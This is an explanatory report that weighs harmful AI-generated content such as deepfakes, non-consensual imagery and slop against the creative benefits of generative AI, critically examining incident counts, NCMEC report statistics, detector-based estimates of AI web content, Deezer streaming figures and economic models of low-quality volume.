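# Weighing harmful AI-generated content against the creative benefits of generative AI

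## The dispute and what each side counts

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A user types a description, or uploads a photograph and asks for changes, and soon has the result, often for free. Developers train these systems on very large collections of human work, mostly from public sources. The best output passes for photographs, recordings or professional prose.

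How much control anyone has over the output depends on where the software runs. A hosted service such as ChatGPT or Midjourney runs on its company's computers, so the company can refuse a prompt, block a finished picture, keep a log or close an account. An open-weight model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, is a file that anyone can download, run and modify outside the developer's control. Hobbyists train copies of it further, or train small add-ons, until it draws one subject or style well, such as an actress's face or watercolour.

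According to the technology news site 404 Media, Civitai, a site where people share model variants, bans sexual images of real people who did not consent, but nothing stops a user from downloading a variant for a celebrity's likeness and a pornographic one and combining them at home. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of reported incidents, found that every "nudify" tool (software that undresses the person in a photograph) that the researchers could identify ran on an open model. Hosted services have also failed to prevent such images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines how users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok sexualise pictures of real people.

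### The two claims

Critics say generative AI fills the internet with harmful material, while defenders say it lets individuals make things they could not make before. Both claims are probably true, because harmful and creative uses rely on the same properties: the output looks real, costs almost nothing and takes no training to produce. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative AI Misuse* that much misuse exploits capabilities developers are working to improve, such as photo-realism.

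Child-protection and anti-abuse groups emphasize the harms most strongly. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that finds child sexual abuse images online, has campaigned against "uncensored" AI systems. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) includes polling in which 82% of UK adults supported government action on such systems. Artists' groups add that companies trained the tools on their members' work without asking and now sell a competitor to it. AI companies and many creators who use the tools emphasize the benefits. "Creator" here means anyone who makes work for others to read, see or hear, paid or unpaid.

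The two sides overlap more than the dispute suggests. *Generative AI (GAI)*, an overview from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, acknowledges that the technology has "many benefits". Marchal and colleagues, who catalogued its misuse, work for Google, which develops generative AI.

### Four kinds of harm and four of benefit

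Some content injures the person it shows. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video of a real person. Sexual or nude images made or shared without the subject's consent are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), whether photographed or computer-generated. Sexual images or videos of children are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including realistic AI-generated ones where the law covers them. These images can injure the subject even when nobody is deceived, because a pupil who knows that a nude picture is fake can still pass it round the school.

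Other content harms people by deceiving them. In one case that Marchal and colleagues collected, scammers used AI to impersonate several of a finance worker's coworkers on a video call, and the worker transferred $25 million. The scam would have failed if the fake had been clearly labeled.

Harmful content, in the strict sense, is material that injures an identifiable person, deceives its audience or is illegal to make or hold. Low quality alone does not make content harmful in this sense. Slop, the low-quality AI-generated material that people make in bulk, usually for views or sales, is a problem because of its volume. A single dull AI-written guidebook injures nobody, but ten thousand of them can make a good guidebook hard to find.

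Creators can also lose income or attention to AI-made work of decent quality. Crowd-out means that human creators produce or post less because such work has entered their market. Dilution means that each work receives less revenue or attention because the number of works grows faster than demand. Slop is harmful because its quality is low, but these losses may well grow as the tools improve, so a filter that removes slop could leave them unchanged.

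Ordinary users make similar complaints. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, written between January 2025 and June 2026, into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions. Deepfake abuse, fraud, unlabelled slop, imitation of artists' styles and job loss each got a subdivision. Among posts about deliberately misleading content, the largest group concerned deepfake abuse, mostly sexual. The posts are a poor guide to how common each harm is, because the largest category, at 45% of posts, was plain user frustration, and Reddit's users are younger, more male and more American than the public.

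On the benefit side, output means more finished work per person or per hour. Quality means better work, as readers, viewers or buyers judge it. Access means work by people who previously lacked the training, money, language or use of their hands to make it. Enjoyment is the pleasure of making or having a work, whether or not anyone pays for it.

Sales figures capture some of the output but hardly any of the enjoyment. Part of what they leave out is what economists call consumer surplus, the value buyers get from purchases beyond what they pay. Some gains can also reduce others. If every writer polishes a story with the same tool, each story may improve while the group's collective diversity (how much its works differ from one another) falls.

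A few uses of generative AI can be counted as both harms and benefits. The misuse cases that Marchal and colleagues gathered include politicians who cloned their own voices to address constituents in their native languages. A voter who had never heard a candidate speak their language might see that as improving access. The researchers objected that the campaigns did not properly disclose the use of AI.

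The relevant measure of both harms and benefits is the marginal effect, which is what generative AI adds to what older tools already made possible. People forged photographs, mass-produced bad guidebooks and made good films long before generative AI existed.

### The first attempt to sort the misuse

Marchal and colleagues, a team of six with three members at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and three elsewhere at Google, collected press reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. They used software that monitors news sites, blogs and social media, along with a manual keyword search, and then removed duplicates, leaving 191 cases. Two team members independently read each report and recorded the tactics used and, where possible, who was responsible and why. Their taxonomy lists ten tactics that exploit what the systems can do, including impersonation, invented personas, non-consensual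 intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material, falsified evidence and mass production. It lists attacks on the systems themselves, such as corrupting a model's training data, separately.

The main finding was that the misuse was ordinary. Nearly nine in ten cases exploited the tools' own capabilities, mostly with little technical skill. The most common tactics involved imitating real or invented people. Swaying public opinion was the most frequent goal at 27%, ahead of profit at 21%, fraud at 18% and harassment at 6%.

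The team also found a good deal of activity, including bulk production of content, that was neither openly malicious nor against the tools' terms of service. 404 Media focused on this finding and argued that people who flood the web with low-effort material are using the products as their makers intended. 80 Level's *Google's New Research Shows How Generative AI Harms the Internet* repeated this interpretation for an audience of game and digital artists.

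The percentages for goals match a table that counts tactics, with 249 entries for 191 cases, so a case with several tactics counts more than a case with one. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) account for 31 entries across all goals, or about 12%, so the 6% for harassment is not the share of sexual abuse. Half of the NCII entries, 11 of 22, are listed under profit because people were selling the images or the service of making them.

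Even 12% is very likely too low, for two reasons that 404 Media, some of whose articles were in the dataset, gave at the time. Many publications avoid the subject of pornography, so fewer stories about it appear. Counting stories also misses how much content each person made. One 404 Media article was about a man who sold images through the membership site Patreon and had made 53,190 non-consensual pictures of celebrities, but he counts only once in a list of press cases. Marchal and colleagues had also warned of bias in press coverage, but they worried that journalists favour sensational incidents, a bias that alone might make sexual abuse overrepresented in the data.

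Surveys support the objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. That is roughly 350 people, compared with 191 cases of every kind in over a year of press coverage. The ranking of harms also differs in other sources. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), which draws on hotline records, victim surveys and fraud figures, finds that observed harm is concentrated in NCII, voice-clone scams and fakes that circulate among peers, and that successful political deepfake videos of public figures play little part.

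Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give the general reason for distrusting incident counts, which depend on how readily people report a harm and how widely they use the system, as well as how often use leads to harm. A count can therefore rise while the tools get safer. In their example of chatbots' replies to people contemplating suicide or self-harm, they estimate that bad replies rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025 while such conversations tripled. For sexual deepfakes, they recommend surveys and platform data because the harm is now too common for lists of incidents to capture.

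Categories can also miss cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, started with harm categories written for adults and had to add types such as sexualisation and compulsive use. The DeepMind taxonomy is still a good list of what people do with these tools, but it is weak evidence of how often they do it.

### What a figure can count

Figures about AI-generated content can measure different things, because each may refer to any of five successive stages between the making of an item and its effect on someone.

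| Rung | What it counts | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Items a tool produced | Nobody can log open-weight models on private computers |
| Posted | Items someone put online, or that investigators found there | Private channels stay hidden, and copies inflate the total |
| Seen | Views, or people who came across an item | One viral item can outweigh a million that nobody opened |
| Reported | Complaints to a platform, hotline or newspaper | Totals move with awareness and reporting rules, and some reports are duplicates or mistakes |
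| People hurt | Individuals who suffered harm | Victims may not know, or may stay silent |

Figures on AI-generated sexual imagery of children differ widely depending on what is counted. American internet companies must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of on their services to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Reports with a link to generative AI numbered 67,000 in 2024, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the 2025 total at 1.5 million. Readers who mistake each report for an AI-made image will conclude that such images increased more than twentyfold. Journalists and Senate staff drew a similar conclusion from an interim figure of 485,000 for the first half of 2025.

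In January 2026, Bloomberg published the explanation, and the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argued for a new reporting form in her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The existing form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for very different reasons. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, and it said that none concerned AI-made material. It had scanned the data for training its AI models and found files that matched known abuse images of real victims. It had set the matching so loosely that many of the hits were probably false.

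For 2025 as a whole, Amazon's AI division accounts for 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports. NCMEC attributes another 182,000 to offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse material. It classifies only about 7,000 of these as users generating or possessing such material, about 30,000 as attempts to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt, and 145,000 as people using AI to "engage or alter" an existing abuse file. A further 133,000 reports contained too little information to show how AI was involved.

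Counting files or victims gives different totals. Over three years, NCMEC staff labelled 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, but the companies that submitted the files had marked only about 11,000 of them that way. Investigators identified more than 275 direct victims in 2024 and 2025. A survey behind UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) suggests that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year.

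A campaigner could honestly quote either 275 or 1.2 million, because the figures measure different things. The first is the number of victims investigators identified, and the second is an estimate based on interviews with children. Pfefferkorn called the low volume of genuine reports "really good news", and it is good news for anyone who feared that Amazon's models were producing hundreds of thousands of abuse images. It is much weaker evidence about how many children have suffered, since a child may never appear in a company's report if classmates share a fake image of them in a private chat.

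Counting benefits takes as much care as counting harms. The number of songs generated differs from the number uploaded, and neither measures how many listeners enjoyed them.

### Kinds of study

Prevalence is the true share of a collection, such as web pages or songs, that is AI-made. Researchers estimate it by checking a random sample in which every item had a known chance of selection. They usually check each item with an AI detector, software that estimates whether a work was made or edited with AI. Detectors make errors in both directions. Sensitivity is the share of AI-made items that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags. With a false-positive rate of 2%, a detector would flag about 20 pages in a sample of 1,000 even if people had written every one.

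An experiment randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI tool, or to see one kind of content or another. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from the treatment, so the treatment explains any clear difference in results. But experiments are often artificial, and an hour's task for a small fee may not be much like a career in illustration.

Researchers can't randomly assign whole markets to be exposed to AI or not. Difference-in-differences instead compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose that new illustrations on one site fall from 100 a day to 70 after image generators arrive, while those on a comparable site unaffected by AI fall from 100 to 90. The estimated effect is a loss of 20 a day, since 10 of the 30 would have been lost anyway. This estimate depends on the assumption that, without image generators, both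 sites would have changed by the same amount.

Surveys are useful for measuring harms that victims don't otherwise report and enjoyment that people don't pay for. But their results depend on respondents' memory and candour and on how the questions are worded, and few respondents will have experienced a rare event. UNICEF and its partners surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children in each country. Where one in 25 reported a sexual deepfake, the national estimate is based on about 40 children.

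Someone judging the trade-off can first decide what to count, then estimate how much online content is AI-made and how the low-quality part of it affects audiences. Sexual images come next, followed by fraud, hate and political deception, each with its own evidence. The benefits to assess after that are creators' gains in output and quality, and those that sales and ratings miss. The effects on other creators and on buyers need separate measurement, as does whether individual gains make work more alike. Harms and benefits can be compared only after this work, which also provides a basis for choosing restrictions and checking how much they burden people who make legitimate work.

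## Estimating how much online content is AI-generated

Because AI detectors err in both directions, the share of a sample that they flag is not its prevalence. The flags add up like this:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen adjustment:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

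Suppose a detector that catches 90% of AI text flags 10% of a sample. If its false-positive rate is 2%, the estimated share of AI text is (10 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 9.1%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the estimate falls by about a third, to (10 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5.9%, and at 10% it falls to zero. The estimate rises if the detector misses more AI text. If it caught only 40%, with 2% false positives, the same 10% flagged would imply a true share of 21%.

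The correction matters much less when the detector flags a large share of the sample. If it flags half, the estimated AI-generated share is 54.5% with one false-positive rate and 52.9% with the other.

A corrected total does not show which flags were wrong. In the 5% case, the detector flags 100 pages in a sample of 1,000, and people wrote 47 of those 100. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* as a warning against treating a detector's score as proof of authorship.

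### Finding the error rates

Developers usually test detectors on text whose origin they know, but a detector that does well on essays can misclassify ordinary web pages because of their menus, price lists and boilerplate. Web pages archived before 2022 make a better test, because hardly anyone published AI-written pages before then and nearly every flag is therefore a mistake.

Visokay and colleagues applied this test to Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. They used Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram, and set it to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection. On pages from before 2022, and therefore before ChatGPT, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Anyone who trusted the raw flags would have concluded that AI wrote more than a quarter of the mixed-language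 pages. The false flags were concentrated on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector more than the prose did.

Those pages might have included some early machine-written text, so the team ran Pangram's newer commercial detector on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This is good evidence that Open Pangram's flags were errors.

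Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be AI-written. The team had to use test collections instead, and it left out any texts that Pangram had used to train the detector. Excluding those texts lowered Open Pangram's measured sensitivity to fully AI-generated English from 90% to 73%. For other languages it was only 36%, measured on output from 2023-era models.

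### About a quarter of web pages

The team sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It took extra pages from the best-connected sites, which a simple random sample would mostly miss, and weighted the results to represent the whole archive. A page qualified if it had at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. The team scored every page with the detector Open Pangram, and also scored the pages containing English with Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model.

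A statistical model then estimated prevalence and the detectors' error rates together. It works much like the correction above, but lets the false-positive rate vary with a page's language, length, domain type and position in the web's network of links. The final estimate also accounts for uncertainty about those rates.

The model estimates that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% probability that the true share was between 22.9% and 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

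AI text is much more common on obscure websites than on prominent ones. The team grouped sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to them. In the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the bottom tier, which includes the sites of a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor, 27.5% did. The bottom two tiers accounted for 79% of the total increase since December 2021.

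Someone who clicked links at random would spend far more time on the central sites than those sites' number of pages suggests, so AI text would make up less than 24% of what they saw. But real readers don't click at random, and the study did not measure traffic.

The estimates also varied by language and domain type. They were 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English, though the second is less certain because only Open Pangram scored those pages. The estimate for .com pages was 29.5%, compared with about 6% for .gov and .edu pages.

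The narrow interval around 23.6% understates the uncertainty. After 2021, detectors can flag more pages either because more are AI-generated or because they misclassify more human-written ones, for example as people pick up chatbots' phrasing. The model lets the detectors' error rates change once, at the end of 2021, and then holds them fixed. Under that assumption, every variant that let prevalence change over time gave an estimate between 22.3% and 24.2%. In a smaller trial, the team instead let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the latest estimate fell anywhere between 9% and 22%. The data were not enough to tell which version was right.

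The second detector, Binoculars, also adds less evidence than it seems to. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the most recent snapshots, and according to the fitted model, it was hardly better than chance on old pages. The estimate therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram. The evidence that AI text has increased is stronger. A version of the model with no growth in AI text fit the data far worse and made sense only if Open Pangram was less accurate than chance on English pages. "About a quarter" is the best available estimate of the level of AI text, but the true figure could well be lower.

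### Why other counts differ

Other 2026 counts seem to contradict this one. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted web pages for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that works on search visibility. Pangram itself analysed social-media posts, and The Decoder, a technology news site, published the results by platform.

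| Source | What it sampled | What it treated as AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages of any age and language, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages of any age, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited | 10% |
| Graphite | English articles published in January to March 2026 | Mostly AI text | 50% |
| Pangram, in The Decoder | LinkedIn posts over 250 words, April to June 2026 | Fully generated | 41% |

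Estimates differ in large part because some cover all pages online and others cover only new ones. Most existing pages are too old to have been written by a chatbot. Graphite looked only at new articles, grouped by when they were published. It ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, dated January 2020 to March 2026, and averaged the results. The AI share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then stayed close to 50% for five quarters.

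Detector error explains little of Graphite's figure. The three detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of the articles that predate ChatGPT, and on average missed under 2% of the articles that Graphite generated with recent models. Correcting for these error rates lowers the figure from 49.9% to about 49.6%. But Graphite generated its test articles in one standard way and did not test AI drafts that a person had rewritten, so it may have missed a good deal of writing that is part AI and part human.

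The share of all pages that contain AI text can keep rising even when the share among new pages stays flat. For example, if 15% of the pages in an archive contain AI text, and each year new pages, half of them AI-written, replace a fifth of the total, the AI share rises to 22% after one year, 28% after two and 32% after three. These increases shrink each year, but Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up, so Graphite's plateau can't fully explain their result. AI text may be spreading on pages that are not articles, such as shop listings and company sites, or owners may be rewriting old pages with AI. Growing detector error could also produce part of the apparent acceleration.

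Graphite guesses that the plateau occurred because publishers noticed AI articles doing badly in search. In a separate study, it found that such articles mostly do not appear in Google and ChatGPT results.

The gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages is harder to explain, because both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl snapshots from the same summer. Pew reported the raw share of pages flagged, without correcting for detector errors. According to Pew's methodology, the detector flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when almost none can have been AI-written. Correcting for that 1% and for the 73% sensitivity reported in the other study raises Pew's figure only to about 12.5%. This calculation is rough because the two teams set the detector's threshold differently.

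The choice of pages matters more. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and other boilerplate, then dropped every page with too little text, which removed 42% of captures across the whole archive. Pew gave the detector the full text of each page. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they hadn't removed boilerplate and short pages. Pew's 10% is below that range, so some of the gap remains unexplained, although they write that the range "brackets" Pew's figure.

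Pew also found that 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI, which is much closer to the other estimates. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they are not a random subset. Fortune (2026) left out this limitation and reported the finding as more than a third of all pages published since ChatGPT's release.

Pangram's LinkedIn figure has similarly been reported without its qualifier. The summary at the top of *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the share of AI-generated posts on LinkedIn as 41%, although the article's text correctly applies that figure only to long posts. For LinkedIn posts of 50 to 250 words, the share was 30%. Length made a bigger difference on X, where Pangram classed 29% of long posts and 9% of shorter ones as AI-generated. On Substack, the share was slightly lower for long posts (10%) than for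 shorter ones (12%).

The posts came from people who had installed Pangram's browser extension and agreed to share what it scanned. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the total at 1,002,627 unique posts of at least 50 words across five platforms. As 404 Media pointed out, this sample is closer to what people see than to what they post. But each post counts once no matter how many users saw it, so the result is not a share of views. People who install an AI detector are also unlikely to be typical LinkedIn users, and Pangram sells AI detection. The result can't be checked against the web counts, because Common Crawl does not reach content behind a login.

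The definition of AI text also varies, and detectors treat mixed writing very differently. Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on 258 texts that people had written with a language model, which typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. A page that someone wrote and then asked a chatbot to tidy up could therefore count as human in one study and as AI in another.

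All of these studies used a Pangram detector for at least part of the work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though Graphite's other two detectors showed the same trend. Even the highest of the figures is well below the 90% of online content that Europol expected AI to generate by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

### Uploads, listening and viewing

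In music, the supply of AI content can far exceed the audience for it. Deezer, a French streaming service, runs its own detector on incoming tracks and publishes figures for both uploads and listening. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports that fully AI-generated tracks rose from 30,000 a day in September 2025 to nearly 75,000 in April 2026, when they made up 44% of all deliveries.

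By October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day. According to its announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), this was more than half of deliveries "on peak days". Paste Magazine's July headline, *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*, doesn't limit the claim to peak days. The April figures imply about 95,000 non-AI tracks a day. If that number has held steady, AI tracks now make up about 49% of deliveries on an average day.

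According to Wendel, fully AI-generated tracks get only 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically bots playing tracks to collect royalties. If the 85% still applies, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all Deezer streams. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) also reported no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads.

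AI tracks make up half of uploads but under half a percent of genuine streams, a contrast that exaggerates how unpopular AI music is. Streams include decades of established songs, while uploads are all new, and most new human tracks probably find few listeners too. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with human tracks uploaded in the same week. Deezer also excludes AI tracks from its recommendations and its own playlists, which must lower their share of streams. People may listen to more AI music on services that recommend it.

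Another Deezer figure seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey for the same announcement, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

The share of people with at least one AI track can be large even when AI tracks are a tiny share of all tracks. If everyone's playlists held 100 tracks and AI tracks turned up at random, an AI share of about 0.8% would produce the 57%. Similarly, a detector that wrongly flagged one human track in 200 would find an "AI track" in 39% of 100-track playlists that contained none. The 57% shows that many listeners have come across AI music, perhaps without knowing it, but not how much of it they play.

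None of these figures covers short video. Evaluating a claim about AI clips on TikTok or YouTube also requires both the AI share of uploads and the AI share of viewing time. Deezer's ratio can't be used to estimate one from the other, because video apps choose most of what their users watch. AI clips could get a larger share of views than of uploads if the recommendation system favoured them.

All of these numbers measure the use of AI, and most AI-made content is not harmful in the strict sense. A roofing contractor's page about gutters, polished by a chatbot, counts as much toward the 24% as an invented news story. Even a count of undisclosed AI text would be a poor measure of deception, since few customers care who wrote the gutter page if the prices are correct. Some of the worst material, such as a fake nude in a private chat or a cloned voice on the phone, never enters the counts.

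## Judging what low-quality volume does to audiences

AI material can be plentiful and still reach few people. About half the tracks Deezer receives are AI-generated, but these get very few genuine plays. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a similar pattern on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, where sellers have uploaded large amounts of AI work that almost nobody buys. Even unsold models can hurt shoppers who have to scroll past hundreds of them.

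Material posted in bulk often reaches people on social media. *Agentic AI Accounts*, a report from the non-profit AI Forensics, which investigates platforms' algorithms, covers 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-generated material. Their roughly 43,000 posts drew more than 4.5 billion views, about 100,000 each. The possible harm here is that viewers lost time they could have spent on something they liked better. We can't tell from view counts whether they would have found anything better, and some viewers presumably enjoyed what they saw.

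The effect on viewers also depends on why they are watching. Emily Thorson, a political scientist at Syracuse University's Maxwell School, points out that someone who opens a video app just for entertainment cares only whether a clip is entertaining. Someone who came to learn about a topic or connect with a community may mind AI content more. For example, an invented wildlife clip might mislead someone who wants to know how otters live, even if it would please someone killing time.

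### Why people make it in bulk

Suppose one clip in 100 becomes a hit and earns its maker $200. The average clip then earns $2, a terrible return on a day of filming. But if a clip takes five minutes and costs a few cents to make, making 50 a week brings in about $100 for about four hours of work. The maker has no reason to care about the 99 clips that failed, although other people spent time swiping past them. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this burden on others a congestion externality and argues that leaving the market alone can therefore be inefficient.

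Researchers at Queensland University of Technology in Australia have interviewed people who do this work. *'Side job, self-employed, high-paid'* (Tang and Wikström, 2024) describes a trade that pays clip makers, the platforms that host the clips and middlemen who teach the method. TikTok runs advertisements between clips, so it earns money as long as people keep scrolling. It advised creators who wanted promotion to "continuously share fresh and diverse content" that needs no big budget, which is close to what AI tools do best.

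A later study from the same university draws on fieldwork in China between 2023 and 2025. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), a typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week, and some reported earning between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month. Creators studied viral clips to work out a formula, tested it, and then used it to produce videos in bulk across several accounts, dropping formats that failed to attract attention.

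The middlemen sell this method. One of them, Xiaonan, ran six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each, and said in a live-streamed tutorial that he had earned over US$5,500 from TikTok in a single month. He also charged for access to a chat group where he shared prompts, headlines and hashtags. People who sell courses have a reason to advertise high earnings, and interviews with working creators leave out those who earned nothing and gave up. The figures show that slop can pay well, but they are a poor guide to what most people make from it.

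Xiaonan told Tang and Wikström that many of his students were housewives, unemployed people and college students. A stay-at-home mother said the work was more pleasant than driving passengers or delivering food. MPR News (2025) reports that Mark Lawrence I Garilao, who runs a channel of AI kitten clips, finds making them creative and fun, though it also quotes critics who call such videos spam. The income and enjoyment are real benefits, even if the videos are bad.

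Advertising also pays for slop on ordinary websites. Companies buy much of their web advertising through automated auctions, so their ads can land on junk sites their staff have never seen. Deepsee.io, a firm that sells fraud detection, analysed about 20,000 sites in August 2025 and flagged 70% as content farms, according to Digiday's *AI slop myths, debunked*. AI had generated 67% of the content on those farms, and 54% of the farms were offering advertising space for automated sale. Digiday does not explain how Deepsee.io picked the sites, so the 70% figure can't be generalised to the whole web.

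### How better tools can make audiences worse off

Tianxin Zou, a marketing professor at the University of Florida, and two colleagues used an economic model to study how a content market changes as the output of AI tools improves from slop to expert-level work. The University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* summarizes their reasoning. Cheap tools let many novices enter the market with barely acceptable work, which congests the recommendation system. Consumers then come across professional work less often, and some may leave the platform. Professionals lose because their work is harder to notice.

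This can happen even when the tools improve every novice's work. As a made-up example (not from the study), suppose 100 professionals make clips worth 10 points each to a viewer, and 100 novices make clips worth 2. A viewer who can't tell them apart beforehand gets 6 points per clip on average. Then an AI tool raises the novices' clips to 4 points and attracts 800 more novices. The average falls to 4.6, and the professionals' share of views drops from half to a tenth.

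If the tool improves further and novices' clips reach 8 points, the average rises to 8.2, well above its starting level. In this example, viewers are worse off than they were without AI until novices' clips reach about 5.6 points, and better off beyond that.

In the example, professionals still get only a tenth of the views. The study predicts that they will eventually benefit by using AI to improve their own work. That helps them only if the platform or its users can pick out the better work, or if people start watching more overall.

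Zou and his colleagues recommend that platforms label AI content, since consumers who could identify the professionals "could just go to them". In the example, those viewers would again get 10 points per clip. But Zou also advises professionals to build AI into their work. Once they do, an AI label no longer distinguishes them from the novices, so a label identifying the maker would be more useful.

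The model shows how slop could do harm, but it doesn't measure whether any real platform is below the turning point. According to the university's account, video may still be in the slop phase. Short dramas in China would be a good place to check, because AI now makes so much of the supply. The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined* reports that more than 50,000 AI-made titles appeared on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in March 2026, at a tenth of the cost of live action.

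According to Sixth Tone, AI accounted for 95% of the roughly 128,000 short dramas released in the first quarter of the year. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reports that one company, Zeelin, produced 8,000 minutes of video in May. These figures measure supply and don't show whether viewers are better or worse off. A chart of the most-watched titles wouldn't show that either, because if AI makes nearly everything on offer, its titles will fill most of the top places whether or not viewers prefer them.

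### What LinkedIn users respond to

In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) found that AI writing on LinkedIn was associated with more engagement, though readers might be expected to ignore it if it were simply worse. They studied 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, written by 420,288 people between June 2025 and February 2026. A detector called EditLens scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. The team measured engagement as the number of reactions, such as likes, plus the number of comments.

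Popular authors might use AI more or less than others, so the main analysis compared each post only with other posts by the same author. This was possible for 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors. A score 0.1 higher was associated with 1.5% more engagement, a small difference of about one extra reaction or comment on the median post, which had 76.

For each 0.1 rise in the score, posts were also 3% longer, about 12% less likely to contain a link and 5% more likely to ask readers to follow the author. Ten such features together accounted for 92.4% of the extra engagement, with length contributing 59.9% and links 34.0%. Closing questions and requests to comment, share or follow added only 4.8%, while formatting and sentiment slightly reduced the total. With all ten features held constant, the remaining association between AI and engagement was indistinguishable from zero.

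The result also depends on which posts are compared. The percentages below follow from the study's regression coefficients.

| Comparison | Change in engagement per 0.1 rise in AI score |
|---|---|
| Posts by the same author | +1.5% |
| Posts by the same author, with the ten features held constant | about 0 |
| Posts by any author, nothing held constant | −1.2% |
| Posts by any author, with follower count and date held constant | +0.9% |
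| Posts by any author, with length, links, topic and other features also held constant | −2.6% |

The last row means that among posts of similar length on similar topics, those with more AI got less engagement. This might be because better-liked authors use less AI. The study therefore supports the narrow claim that an author's more AI-heavy posts do slightly better than their other posts, mostly because they are longer and have fewer links.

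Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time and compared the first and second halves of each author's posting period. Those whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 gained 5.6% in engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often. Those whose score fell by that much lost 6.4% in engagement but also posted 4.5% more often. Authors whose score barely changed posted 5.7% less. AI adoption can't be the whole reason for the extra posting if people who cut back on AI also posted more.

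In this observational study, authors chose for themselves when to use AI. Someone announcing a new job might care more about that post, write at greater length and ask a chatbot to polish it. The post would attract more congratulations than usual even if the chatbot had added nothing. Comparing posts by the same author can't remove this problem, because an author's effort varies from post to post. The 92.4% figure has the same weakness because it describes correlations among the features, the AI scores and engagement. It can't show that AI made posts longer or that the extra length brought more reactions.

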